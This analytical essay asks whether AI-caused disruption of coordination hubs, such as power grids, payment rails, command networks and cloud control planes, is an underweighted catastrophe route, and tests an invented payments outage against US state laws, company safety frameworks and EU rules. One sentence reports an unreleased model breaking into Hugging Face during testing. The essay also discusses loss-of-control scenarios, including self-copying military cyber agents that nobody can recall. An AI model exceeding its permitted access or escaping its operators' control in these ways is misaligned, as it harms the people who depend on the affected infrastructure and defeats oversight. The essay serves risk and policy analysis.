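# Disruption of critical nodes as a route to AI catastrophe, compared with mass-casualty scenarios

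## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Discussions of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) mostly concern events that kill very large numbers of people or end human control, such as an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war that starts from a false warning, or a takeover by AI systems that nobody can switch off. Societies depend on control rooms, payment networks and computing services, which organisations use to coordinate with one another. Engineers and emergency planners have studied for decades how these systems fail, and some writers on AI risk now treat their failure as a possible route to catastrophe.

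The claim is that an AI system, or people using one, could do catastrophic harm without first killing many people, by disabling a few coordination hubs, the points through which decisions, payments or signals pass between organisations. People might die later as pumps stopped and pharmacies ran out, but the death toll would be a poor measure of the damage. The claim is also that current threat models, meaning accounts of who or what could cause a harm, how, and with what result, give this route too little weight.

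That is two claims, one about how dangerous it would be to stop a few hubs and one about whether governments neglect that danger. The danger might be grave but already taken as seriously as it should be, or it might be neglected and not deserve more attention.

Part of the disagreement comes from how people describe a catastrophe. A mass-casualty framing measures it by the number of people killed and injured. For example, one participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgements of 272 experts, wrote that even practical safeguards could not bring the harm from dangerous AI capabilities below 100 deaths. A disruption framing measures it by which functions a society lost, for how many people and for how long. Infrastructure policy has used the disruption framing for years. *National Critical Functions*, a list from the US cybersecurity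 agency CISA, includes distributing electricity and providing satellite navigation and timing. A function qualifies if its disruption would have a "debilitating effect" on security, the economy or public health. A US statute of 2001, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, defines critical infrastructure in nearly the same terms, and neither definition includes a number of deaths.

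### Nodes, hubs and how they fail

A critical node is a component whose failure stops many other parts of a system that have no quick substitute for it, such as the only water main into a village. The term "critical infrastructure" is too broad for the claim. An issue brief from Auburn (2025) argues that the United States has broadened that term over thirty years, making it less useful for setting priorities. A coordination hub is a critical node that carries decisions, payments or signals between organisations, rather than goods. If an ambulance dispatch room stops working, for example, the vehicles, crews and hospital beds are still there, but nobody knows where to send the crews.

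Two infrastructures are interdependent when each needs the other to work. A waterworks needs electricity for its pumps, and many power stations need water for cooling. *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, 2001) cites the 1998 failure of a single telecommunications satellite, Galaxy 4, as evidence that trouble in one infrastructure affects others directly and indirectly.

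A cascading failure spreads because each failed component overloads the next one or deprives it of something it needs. Overload happens on roads when police close a motorway and the diverted traffic jams the side streets. CIPedia's *Cascading Failure*, an entry in a glossary of infrastructure protection, includes definitions of both kinds. The definition from international electrical standards describes power lines and generators tripping in sequence under excessive load. Rinaldi and colleagues describe a disruption in one infrastructure that makes a component fail in a second, which then disrupts the second as a whole.

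A common-cause failure can resemble a cascading failure, but the components stop at once because they share a supplier, program, location or update, and none of them has to damage another. CIPedia's *Common Cause Failure* gives the example of a collapsed bridge that blocks the road above and the shipping below, and breaks the gas, power and telephone lines it carried. The IEC, which sets international electrical standards, notes in its definition that such failures make redundancy less effective.

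Suppose each of two payment networks is down one day in a hundred. If they fail independently, both are down together one day in ten thousand. Now suppose a tenth of each network's failures come from a software supplier that both use. Those shared failures alone take out both networks one day in a thousand. Including the days when separate failures happen to coincide, the total is about eleven times the original figure. The second network is still worth having, but it provides much less protection than an owner who assumes independent failures would expect.

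*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that simultaneous failures of services do not by themselves show a cascade, in which one failure causes another. Two systems may also fail together because they run the same faulty program. Cutting the links between systems limits a cascade but does not prevent failures from a shared fault.

### What the hubs do

Electricity networks store little energy compared with what they deliver, so supply has to match demand from second to second. Grid operators watch readings from substations, tell power stations to raise or lower output, and open or close breakers remotely. They do this through operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. Every household and firm on the network depends on that balance, as do the other hubs once their backup batteries and generators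 run out.

Payment rails are the shared networks over which banks and firms move money to one another. Card purchases, salaries and tax refunds all end as changes to bank balances, and the rail carries the instructions and settles what the banks then owe each other. When a rail stops, people still have their money but can't move it or prove that it has moved, so a wholesaler with plenty of stock may refuse to deliver to a shop that has enough in its account to pay. Cash and credit between people who trust each other can substitute for a while, mostly for small sums.

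A command network carries orders from headquarters to units and brings reports back. Commanders depend on it, as do political leaders, who need to know what their forces are doing and be able to stop them. If the network is lost, the tanks and aircraft remain, but the people with weapons are left acting on old orders or their own judgement.

The cloud control plane is the least familiar of the four. Cloud companies rent out computing, and the control plane starts, stops, connects and authorises everything running on their service. If it fails, programs already running may carry on, but their owners may be unable to replace them after a crash, add capacity or let staff log in. Cloud customers include banks, hospitals and shops. According to *Converging Risks* (2026), a study by the Federation of American Scientists, governments and armed forces also rely increasingly on commercial clouds for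 storage, processing and running AI models, which exposes them to risks they only partly control.

These dependencies make it hard to say how far a hub's failure would spread, but they do not show that it would spread at all. Backup power, manual procedures and rival suppliers may stop it, and how well they work has to be checked for each system.

### Three outcomes

People use the word "catastrophe" for events of very different sizes. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, reserves it for existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A government minister might use it for a week without electricity. Showing that AI could cause such an outage is only a small part of showing that it could cause an existential catastrophe.

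A costly outage ends with the old service restored under the same institutions. Such outages are well documented because utilities, banks and regulators keep records. There is no agreed line between a short outage and a long one, but PreventionWeb's *Power Outage/ or Blackout* notes a US government usage in which "long-term" begins at 72 hours. It also lists the indices that electricity companies report, including the average length of interruption per customer. Ten hours without power for a tenth of the customers gives the same average as one hour for everybody, though only the ten-hour cut is likely to spoil food or drain the battery of a medical device. FAS's scheme for describing harm avoids combining size and duration in this way. It treats them separately, along with "systemic depth", which is how far the harm reaches into political, economic and social systems and how hard it is to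 remedy.

In a lasting collapse, services stay down for months or years. An argument that this could happen has to explain why repair fails, not just how severe the initial damage is or how long the outage lasts. The most likely explanation is that repair depends on the services that have stopped. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a loop in which a communications failure hinders the emergency response, the delay holds up repairs, and the communications failure gets worse. They also describe a society that keeps its equipment, expertise and knowledge but can no longer get them to where people need them, which is the simplest form of the claim about hubs. Data on how long backup supplies last, how many replacement parts and trained people exist, and whether operators have ever restarted the system from a complete shutdown would help support this claim.

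Then there is permanent loss, which Sienicki and Sienicki divide into human extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which no recovery is possible, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Here the burden of proof changes in kind. A society that has not recovered after ten years has not recovered after ten years; permanence requires a reason why every realistic way back has closed. Their accounting makes the gap visible:

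P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

Q is the chance that humanity avoids all three permanent endings after a civilisation-scale catastrophe. To use invented numbers, if the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent and Q is 99 per cent, the chance of permanent loss by that route is 0.1 per cent. If Q is 90 per cent instead, that chance rises tenfold, to 1 per cent. Records of past outages help in estimating how often hubs fail and for how long, but they are very little help in estimating Q, because the societies in those records recovered. The last term covers cases that need not involve an outage, such as a gradual surrender of decisions to machines.

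The claim about hubs is therefore worth taking seriously even if disrupting them could cause only a lasting collapse or an outage large enough to count as a national disaster. Extending the claim to extinction or permanent loss of control requires further argument.

### Three kinds of actor

A stopped payment network looks much the same to its users whoever or whatever stopped it. For prevention, the cause matters a great deal.

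When a state or criminal group uses AI as a tool, the system can work exactly as its user intends and needs little autonomy. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore leave autonomy out of their factors for misuse, which are the system's capability, its access to the outside world, the severity of the misuse and the weakness of safeguards. The relevant evidence is how much AI adds to such groups' existing abilities and whether they want the result. For example, a state that trades through the same payment systems as its enemy has a reason not to disrupt them.

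An AI system may also act against its operators' wishes. FAS uses the *International AI Safety Report 2026* definition of loss of control, in which general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. FAS also compares such a system to an insider, who is dangerous because they already have credentials and know the place. Showing this threat requires more than a test of skill; it also requires evidence that a system would pursue the harm, that somebody had given it the necessary access, and that its overseers would fail to notice or stop it in time.

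The remaining case is an accident in a system that AI runs or repairs. Bales gives blackouts and hospital shutdowns as examples, and adds that because accidents also happen without AI, AI makes matters worse only if it causes more harm than whatever it replaced. That could happen if AI makes more mistakes but is cheap enough that firms adopt it anyway, or if it makes fewer mistakes but so many connected systems depend on it that each mistake does more damage. AI could also prolong an outage it didn't cause if operators had let their skills lapse and could no longer restore the service by hand.

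These cases can overlap. An attacker may exploit permissions that a careless operator gave to an AI agent, and nobody may know in the first hours of a failure which kind it is. FAS considers that uncertainty dangerous in itself, because a government that mistakes an accident for an attack may retaliate.

### What "underweighted" could mean

The claim that threat models give hubs too little weight is hard to assess without a definition of "weight". If it means that nobody has thought of the problem, it is false. Two of the four examples of catastrophic AI risk in *Dark Speculation* (2025) are disruption of critical infrastructure and compromise of energy systems. FAS includes coordinated attacks on power grids and financial networks among its worst cases, and uses the phrase "critical nodes" in the same passage. According to PreventionWeb's *Critical Infrastructure Failure*, United Nations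 terminology already classes infrastructure failure as a sudden-onset disaster, along with earthquakes and flash floods.

Several authors report that related topics are neglected. Bales finds that the academic literature comparatively neglects routes other than AI takeover. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes a similar complaint about catastrophes that build up through smaller, connected disruptions. An overview of AI misuse from the Center on Long-Term Risk lists "decay", structural failure without a single destructive war or dramatic takeover, among its less-discussed categories. Each of these topics is broader than the sudden loss of a few hubs, so their reported neglect makes it somewhat plausible that the narrower topic is neglected too, but doesn't establish it.

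One precise version of the claim is that the definition in a law or company policy may exclude a long outage that kills few people and breaks nothing, because its threshold is a number of deaths or an amount of property damage. Anyone can test this by checking whether the text covers a described outage.

Another version of the claim concerns how much effort goes to each kind of risk. A definition can cover hub failure even while the people who test AI models spend their time on biological weapons and funders pay for the same work. Checking this version means counting the published tests that measure the ability to disrupt hubs, assessing how realistic those tests are, and comparing the money and staff devoted to each kind of risk. Low figures for hubs would show that they get less attention, but not that they should get more.

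In the expected-loss version of the claim, hubs are underweighted if their expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do, is high relative to the attention they receive, compared with other routes. This version matters most for policy and is the hardest to check. *Dark Speculation* describes the loss distributions for its four examples as unknown, including their averages and the likelihood of extreme cases. Measuring harm in money instead of deaths does not automatically strengthen the case for hubs. FAS cites damage of over $10 billion from NotPetya, a piece of self-spreading malware, and over $10 trillion from the COVID-19 pandemic. On those figures, the pandemic did about a thousand times more financial damage, even without counting its deaths.

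Low attention can also reflect a considered judgement. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, the economics blogger Noah Smith imagines the software in farm machinery failing after people have lost the skill to repair it, with starvation beginning within weeks. He still ranks this below an engineered pandemic because no company has a monopoly on AI, so if one system sabotages the tractors, people can use another to fix them. This is a serious argument, and it is strongest where the failure is confined to one kind of software. It is weaker for coordination hubs, because the rival AI runs in a data centre that needs electricity, and its customers reach it through a network and a cloud control plane that may also have stopped working.

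## How laws, company policies and regulators define catastrophe

A specific outage makes it easiest to see whether a definition leaves out hubs. Suppose an AI model causes, or helps somebody cause, a failure that stops payments for 30 million people for three days. The economy loses $40 of output per person each day, or $3.6 billion in all. Nobody dies or is seriously injured, nothing is physically damaged, and every bank balance is correct when the service returns.

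This invented case leaves out the injuries that a real outage would probably cause, so it isolates the question of whether lost coordination counts as a catastrophe by itself.

The definitions of catastrophe determine which dangers an AI developer must look for in advance, describe publicly and report when they occur. If an outage falls outside them, the developer may have no AI-specific duty to consider it, even though the attack that caused it would be a crime under older laws.

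### California's wording, before and after

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. The enacted text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing such risks.

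The payments case passes the $1 billion figure after 20 hours. The difficulty is whether lost output is property.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, the July draft instead covered "damage to rights in money or property", with the same $1 billion threshold. Its casualty threshold was more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, which legislators had halved by September.

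The payments case may have fallen outside the July draft as well as the final law. A bank deposit is legally a right, because the bank owes the customer money, and a customer who can't use it for three days might argue that the outage damaged that right. But most of the $3.6 billion does not come from damage to a right. A café that sells no lunches for three days loses income it expected but had no right to, because nobody had ordered the lunches. The draft most clearly covered the cost of delay to people who were already owed money, which could easily be less than $1 billion.

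The final law defines property as "tangible or intangible", which restores some of what the change removed, since deposits, data and contractual rights can be intangible property. The definition may still not cover the café's unsold lunches, or the deposits, which were inaccessible for three days but neither damaged nor lost. Standard American liability insurance lists loss of use of undamaged property separately from physical damage, which suggests that drafters who want to cover loss of use usually include it explicitly.

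Under another clause, a fall in the value of company shares (equity) does not count as damage to or loss of property. This clause seems to have no bearing on lost output. Shares are themselves intangible property, and legislators may have excluded them only because the definition would otherwise have covered them. The opposite argument seems weaker, but a lawyer could make it: if purely financial losses never counted, legislators would have had no need to exclude one of them, so perhaps the others are included. The payments case is therefore unclear under SB 53, and probably outside it.

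The change in the conduct requirement may matter more. The July draft covered a model able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". Under the final law, a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. If criminals stop the payments themselves, using a model as an adviser at each step, only the draft covers the conduct. If they give the model a goal and leave it alone, the final law probably covers it too. If a bank's own AI agent stops the payments by mistake during maintenance, neither version applies, unless a court decides that the agent evaded its user's control. A mistake that killed 500 people would be excluded in the same way, so this last gap is not specific to hubs.

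Legislators also narrowed the duty to report incidents. The July draft would have required developers to report a loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property", with no minimum amount. The final law requires death or bodily injury, unless the event also qualifies as a catastrophic risk that has materialized. If a runaway model froze payments but hurt nobody, its developer would have had a fairly clear duty to report it under the draft, but under the final law that duty depends on the argument about property. In a second analysis titled *SB 53* (2025), written for a September hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the narrower incident categories and the equity exemption among changes that answered opponents' concerns.

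California's legislators had thought about infrastructure, but the definition of catastrophic risk that became law in 2025 does not mention it. The July analysis opens with a warning that a frontier model could "become autonomous and disrupt critical infrastructure". SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, specifically covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not to the definition of catastrophic risk.

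### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in 2025 also referred to damage to "rights in money or property". The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's thresholds, list of conduct and definition of property. Governor Kathy Hochul had signed it by late March, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives an effective date of 1 January 2027.

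The payments case has the same result in New York as in California, but New York can revisit its definition more easily. The office that will run the law is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. From 2028, the office must publish a yearly report with any updates it recommends to any part of the law. Financial supervisors are also more likely than most officials to notice that a three-day payments outage fits the definition badly.

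Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Another law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to the other two and describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard. Uncertainty about the word "property" therefore affects developers across the country. Illinois also requires yearly independent audits from 2028, and its auditors may be among the first outsiders who have to decide whether a payments outage belongs in a developer's risk assessment.

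### What the companies count

Company policies came before these laws. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the California, New York and EU rules. However, the policies and the laws use different measures of harm.

OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to decide what safeguards a model needs. The April 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or "economic damage" of hundreds of billions of dollars. Lost output is plainly economic damage, so this definition avoids the problem with the word "property", but the payments outage could still fall short of the threshold. If "hundreds of billions" starts at $200 billion, the outage would have to last about 167 days. An outage with the same daily cost per person across the whole United States, with some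 340 million people, would reach $200 billion in about 15 days.

OpenAI's loss threshold is higher than California's but covers a broader kind of loss. The payments case falls between the two.

OpenAI's safeguards can still apply to models capable of such attacks. The company uses its severity definition to help choose which categories of capability to track, and cybersecurity is one of them. Within a tracked category, the model's level of skill triggers the safeguards, whatever the likely target. The "Critical" level for cybersecurity includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A model able to stop a national payment rail might well reach that level, or the "High" level beneath it, even though the outage would be too small to count as severe harm. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI put its Astra model at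 the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed there.

The framework describes harm differently across categories. For the Critical level in biology, it refers to millions of deaths and significant disruption of public life. For cybersecurity, it refers to catastrophe from "hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI infrastructure", without any figures. The examples do not include payment networks or cloud control planes.

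Two of the five tests for tracking a category are also relevant to hubs. The first requires the harm to be "net new", meaning that the same kind of actor could not have caused it at that scale and cost with the tools of 2021. A regional blackout would be unlikely to meet this test if the attacker were a state that could already cause one, but would easily meet it if the attacker were a small criminal group that had gained the ability. The second requires the harm to be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy. A sudden outage would meet this test, but a slow loss of the skills needed to run a hub by hand might not.

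These definitions may soon change. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models, during testing, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that models were reaching critical thresholds in a document that mostly dates from 2023.

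In May, OpenAI (2026) also published a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It covers risks of more than 50 fatalities or "$1 billion of property damages or losses" from a single incident. Unlike California's SB 53, it does not count serious injuries. It is unclear whether "property" applies to "losses" as well as "damages". If it applies only to "damages", the $3.6 billion counts as losses. If it applies to both, the result is the same as under SB 53. OpenAI says its two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, and their dollar thresholds differ by a factor of at least a hundred.

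Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* many times, and the latest version, 3.4 (2026), took effect in July. The first version, from September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. The payments case is too small to count as a catastrophe by those figures, as it is by OpenAI's. Anthropic was slower to set a formal threshold for cyberattacks. Version 2.2, from May 2025, listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no threshold for it.

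The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets a threshold for models that give enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. It does not put a number on "severe", so the payments case could fall above or below the threshold.

Differences between these policies matter less than they would have before 2025, because all three companies are large enough to be covered by California's SB 53. The law requires each company to manage risks above its $1 billion threshold, even if the company's own policy sets a different threshold for severe harm.

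### The European Union

The EU AI Act comes closest to putting the disruption framing into AI law. Its definition of a "serious incident" includes "serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure", alongside death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. Such disruption qualifies even if nobody dies, and there is no minimum financial loss. The AI system can be an indirect cause of a serious incident.

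Payments would probably qualify as critical infrastructure, because EU law includes banking among its essential services, and three days without them for 30 million people is serious. But the disruption is hard to call irreversible, because the service came back. The definition applies "irreversible" to the disruption of the infrastructure, not to its consequences, so permanent effects such as lost output or a bankruptcy would probably not count. On the more natural reading, the one AI law that specifically covers hub failure leaves out most costly outages, because operators eventually fix them. It would cover a lasting collapse only if the damage were beyond repair.

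The Act also has a broader concept, "systemic risk", for the most capable general-purpose models. It covers risks that arise from a model's advanced capabilities and significantly affect the EU market, including through harm to public security or to society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss, and the Act's preamble gives disruption of critical sectors as an example. If a model's capabilities made the payments attack possible, that risk would probably count as systemic.

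The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply, turns this into specific duties. Signatories must assess the risk of "cyber offence", defined as enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical systems such as critical infrastructure. OpenAI's compliance framework repeats most of this wording, including the point that a model might add to the risk by lowering barriers for attackers or increasing their potential impact. The code covers models that only help a human attacker, so it covers cases like that of the criminals who used a model as an adviser, which SB 53 leaves out.

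The code gives a signatory two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure after learning that its model was involved, but ten days to report a death. The shorter deadline is evidence that not everyone ranks such disruption below deaths, though it need not mean that the code's drafters thought the disruption worse. Other operators may need an early warning to protect themselves, whereas faster reporting cannot undo a death.

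### Rules that start from the hub

Financial regulators instead identify the organisations that many others depend on and regulate them directly, whether the threat is an AI system, a criminal or a flood.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Each register shows only one firm's dependence on its suppliers, but by combining thousands of them, supervisors can see when firms with no direct link to each other rent computing from the same company. A failure at that company could affect all of them at once.

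Supervisors then judge which suppliers are critical. They consider how much a large failure at the supplier would affect the stability, continuity or quality of financial services, how important its customers are to the financial system, and whether those customers use it for critical functions. They also consider how hard the supplier would be to replace, given the alternatives and the difficulty of moving data and programs elsewhere. This is close to a legal test for a critical node, because it covers both how many institutions depend on a supplier and whether they could replace it quickly. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors published their first list, naming 19 critical providers, including the European arms of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. Supervisors can inspect these companies, issue recommendations and fine them for failing to cooperate.

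Under Britain's critical third parties regime, whose detailed rules took effect in January 2025, the Treasury may designate a supplier if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how heavily essential activities rely on the services, how many financial firms use them, and what types of firms those are. The test does not require a minimum number of deaths or amount of property damage.

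DORA also sets numerical thresholds for the disruption caused by individual incidents. Firms classify an incident by the clients and transactions affected, its duration, its geographical spread, any loss of data, the importance of the service and the cost. The detailed rules include thresholds of 100,000 clients affected and a duration of 24 hours, or two hours of downtime for a service that supports a critical function. The payments case easily exceeds these thresholds, provided that DORA covers the firm running the service.

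These rules weaken the claim that governments neglect hubs, at least in finance, but they don't refute it. DORA does not cover electricity grids or military command networks, which come under other rules or none. Resilience rules also impose duties on the hub and its customers, not on the developer of a model that might attack it. DORA requires the most important financial firms to undergo tests that simulate real attacks, normally every three years, but an AI model's abilities can change a great deal in that time.

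### The payments case under each definition

The table assumes that the outage happens where each rule applies.

| Definition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and the New York and Illinois laws | Unclear, probably misses | Over $1 billion, but lost output may not be property; a cyberattack counts only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Unclear | "Rights in money" covers some of the loss; helping an attacker was enough |
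| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Misses | Lost output counts, but $3.6 billion is far below hundreds of billions |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Unclear | "Property damages or losses" has two readings |
| Anthropic, 2023 policy | Misses | Too small, as for OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | Unclear | No figure for "severe" |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | Probably misses | Serious, but the service came back |
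| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Probably meets | No threshold in deaths or money; needs a link to the model's advanced capabilities |
| DORA, major incident | Meets | Far more than 100,000 clients and 24 hours |
| UK critical third parties test | Probably meets | Applies to the supplier, if an outside supplier's failure could stop payments on this scale |

The definitions that clearly or probably cover the case have no minimum number of deaths or value of damaged property, partly because the definitions serve different purposes. DORA's incident threshold is meant to capture ordinary disruptions at banks, and not every event above it is a catastrophe. The fairest comparison is between the American state laws and the EU's concept of systemic risk, since both identify risks that developers of the most capable models should address. Between those two, the difference in wording does affect whether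 the case is covered.

### Why count deaths and damage at all?

Drafters have good reasons to prefer deaths and property damage as measures of catastrophe. Officials can count deaths and value damaged equipment, but estimating lost output requires assuming what would have happened otherwise. The $3.6 billion in the payments case assumes that the lost activity never returns, though people who could not buy a washing machine during the disruption may buy it once it ends. If the economy later makes up more than about 72 per cent of the loss, the total falls below $1 billion and the event no longer qualifies as a catastrophe. A company facing a fine of up to $1 million per violation, as in California, would contest the estimate.

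Financial losses can also be large without being disastrous. The total value of shares can fall by many billions in an ordinary day's trading, which is one good argument for not counting lost equity value. A high threshold also helps direct attention to the most severe risks. OpenAI says its own is meant to ensure that these risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safeguards deal with many smaller harms.

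Counting deaths also lets regulators compare different dangers. A regulator choosing between work on pandemics and on power grids needs a common measure, and deaths are the obvious one.

The first of these arguments, that only deaths and damage can be counted, is the weakest. DORA shows that firms can count disruption too. In the payments case, 30 million people lost a service for 72 hours, or 2.16 billion person-hours, and the operator's records would establish most of that within days. That count is more reliable than the $3.6 billion figure. It may also be more reliable than the death toll of a real outage, since some deaths would come later and indirectly, and statisticians would have to estimate how many people would have died anyway. A definition based on deaths and damage is not clearly easier to enforce either. SB 53 already requires a company to judge whether a risk is "foreseeable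 and material" and whether a model would "materially contribute" to harm, and both are harder to settle than how long a payment system was down.

Comparability is a better argument, because there is no agreed rate for converting hours without payments into deaths. Both can be expressed in money, but the existing thresholds imply different rates. California's two figures equate one death or serious injury with $20 million of property damage, and OpenAI's imply something like $100 million of economic damage. When US transport officials assess safety measures, they value preventing one death at a little over $13 million. At that rate the payments case is equivalent to roughly 270 deaths, more than five times California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. The figure is only a rough guide, since it comes from what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves. But it suggests that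 the loss is not trivial beside 50 casualties, and that the case falls outside, or may fall outside, these definitions because of the kind of loss involved.

Legislators could keep the thresholds they have and add another, such as the loss of an essential service for more than 10 million people for more than 48 hours. The payments case would then qualify without any argument about property. The hard part would be setting the numbers high enough to exclude the outages that utilities and banks already handle. Any choice would be somewhat arbitrary, but so is the casualty threshold, which California lowered from 100 to 50 in about two months.

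## Published arguments that AI catastrophe could begin with lost coordination

Legal definitions specify which outages count as a catastrophe, but not how an outage could grow into one. Several recent works propose explanations. Some start with a sudden attack, and others with a society that has already lost part of its ability to respond, so that a shock it would once have absorbed does lasting damage.

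### A weapon that nobody can recall

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, come closest to the claim about hubs. They write about fully autonomous AI agents that armed forces might build to plan and carry out cyberattacks. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. States have reasons to build these agents and aim them at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening those services is a way to coerce an enemy. A small state without nuclear weapons might also want a "cyber dead hand", an agent that would retaliate by itself if an enemy destroyed the government.
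2. States that fear falling behind will field the agents before testing them fully, which makes it more likely that one gets out of control.
3. A runaway tank soon needs fuel and ammunition. A runaway program needs neither, and if it can copy itself across many networks, no single seizure or disconnection will remove it.
4. Losing control of one such agent could therefore be catastrophic.

Dubber and Lazar use "catastrophic" for something less severe than the existential catastrophe that Bales has in mind. They borrow the legal scholar Richard Posner's definition, which covers unlikely events with enormous losses and puts the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami near the bottom of the scale. That tsunami killed well over 200,000 people, so their benchmark is a mass-casualty event even though they worry mainly about infrastructure.

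They concede that in mid-2025 there was no public evidence that anyone had deployed such an agent, and that software able to direct a whole operation reliably was still only a possibility. The premise about skill is easier to accept now, because OpenAI has since placed a model at its Critical level for cybersecurity.

The step from the third premise to the conclusion is harder to accept. A program can be very hard to remove and still fail to keep the electricity off. It might sit on thousands of machines while operators run the pumps by hand. Dubber and Lazar point to NotPetya and a similar program, WannaCry, which together caused more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 although neither could adapt to what it encountered. This is good evidence that crude code can spread around the world, but poor evidence that it could cause a catastrophe, since $14 billion was less than 0.02 per cent of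 the world's output that year.

They also answer the objection that autonomous agents are too brittle to work unsupervised, arguing that computer networks are easier for a machine to read than a battlefield because the traffic follows fixed formats. This seems right about moving through a network. Fixed formats help much less with predicting what a regional power grid will do when part of it stops, because that depends on physics and on the people in the control room.

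Dubber and Lazar propose three kinds of safeguard. To stop the agents spreading, governments should not hand them to proxy groups, and researchers should weigh the risks before publishing the most capable tools. Defenders should develop decoys that lure an agent somewhere they can study it, and better ways to spot odd behaviour in control systems. Operators should divide their networks into segments, keep manual overrides and store critical records offline. Dubber and Lazar admit that much of this is old advice that operators have put off following because of the cost. Unlike the other safeguards, manual control helps whatever caused the failure, so it would be worth having even if nobody built these agents.

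They doubt that a treaty could take its place. Inspectors would struggle to verify compliance, because a state that reveals how its cyber weapon works destroys the weapon's value, and stolen code spreads more easily than uranium.

Dubber and Lazar also claim that two research communities have overlooked the danger. In their view, AI safety researchers describe loss of control without saying how an AI would turn it into large-scale damage, while ethicists of war concentrate on robots that shoot people. This only modestly supports the idea that threat models underweight hubs, because Dubber and Lazar discuss selected books and papers, and a count of the literature might give a different result.

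### When the means of response go

In *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt (2025) define a disempowerment spiral as a feedback loop in which a threat reduces an actor's ability to respond to that same threat. For a group, this ability has three parts: working out what is wrong, doing something about it, and acting together. They give the loss of telecommunications, a coordination hub, as an example of something that would damage all three at once.

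Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt compare the loss of coordination to HIV, which destroys the immune system so that the patient dies of an infection a healthy body would have fought off. A society might likewise survive the loss of its communications but not whatever came next. They add that the point of no return usually comes well before the visible end. For example, a country may have lost a war once it can no longer make weapons, even if its army fights on for another year.

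From this they argue that most existential risk is at least partly spiral-like. They reason that humanity endangers itself more than asteroids do, that it currently has a fair amount of control over its surroundings, and that hardly anybody wants the worst outcomes. If one happens, people must therefore have lost control along the way, and it is easier to think of stories in which this happens gradually than all at once. They say they have no "tight argument" for this. The last premise looks the weakest, because how easily people can think of a story is weak evidence of how likely it is. Their definition is also very broad. Cults, burnout and failing companies all fit it, so showing that a hub failure fits too would not establish much.

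The idea helps separate attacks from accidents, because a spiral needs a continuing cause. A human attacker or a runaway agent may attack again as engineers repair the damage. A faulty software update may disable a great many machines, but engineers can repair them without opposition, so an accident can spiral only if the outage itself hinders repairs.

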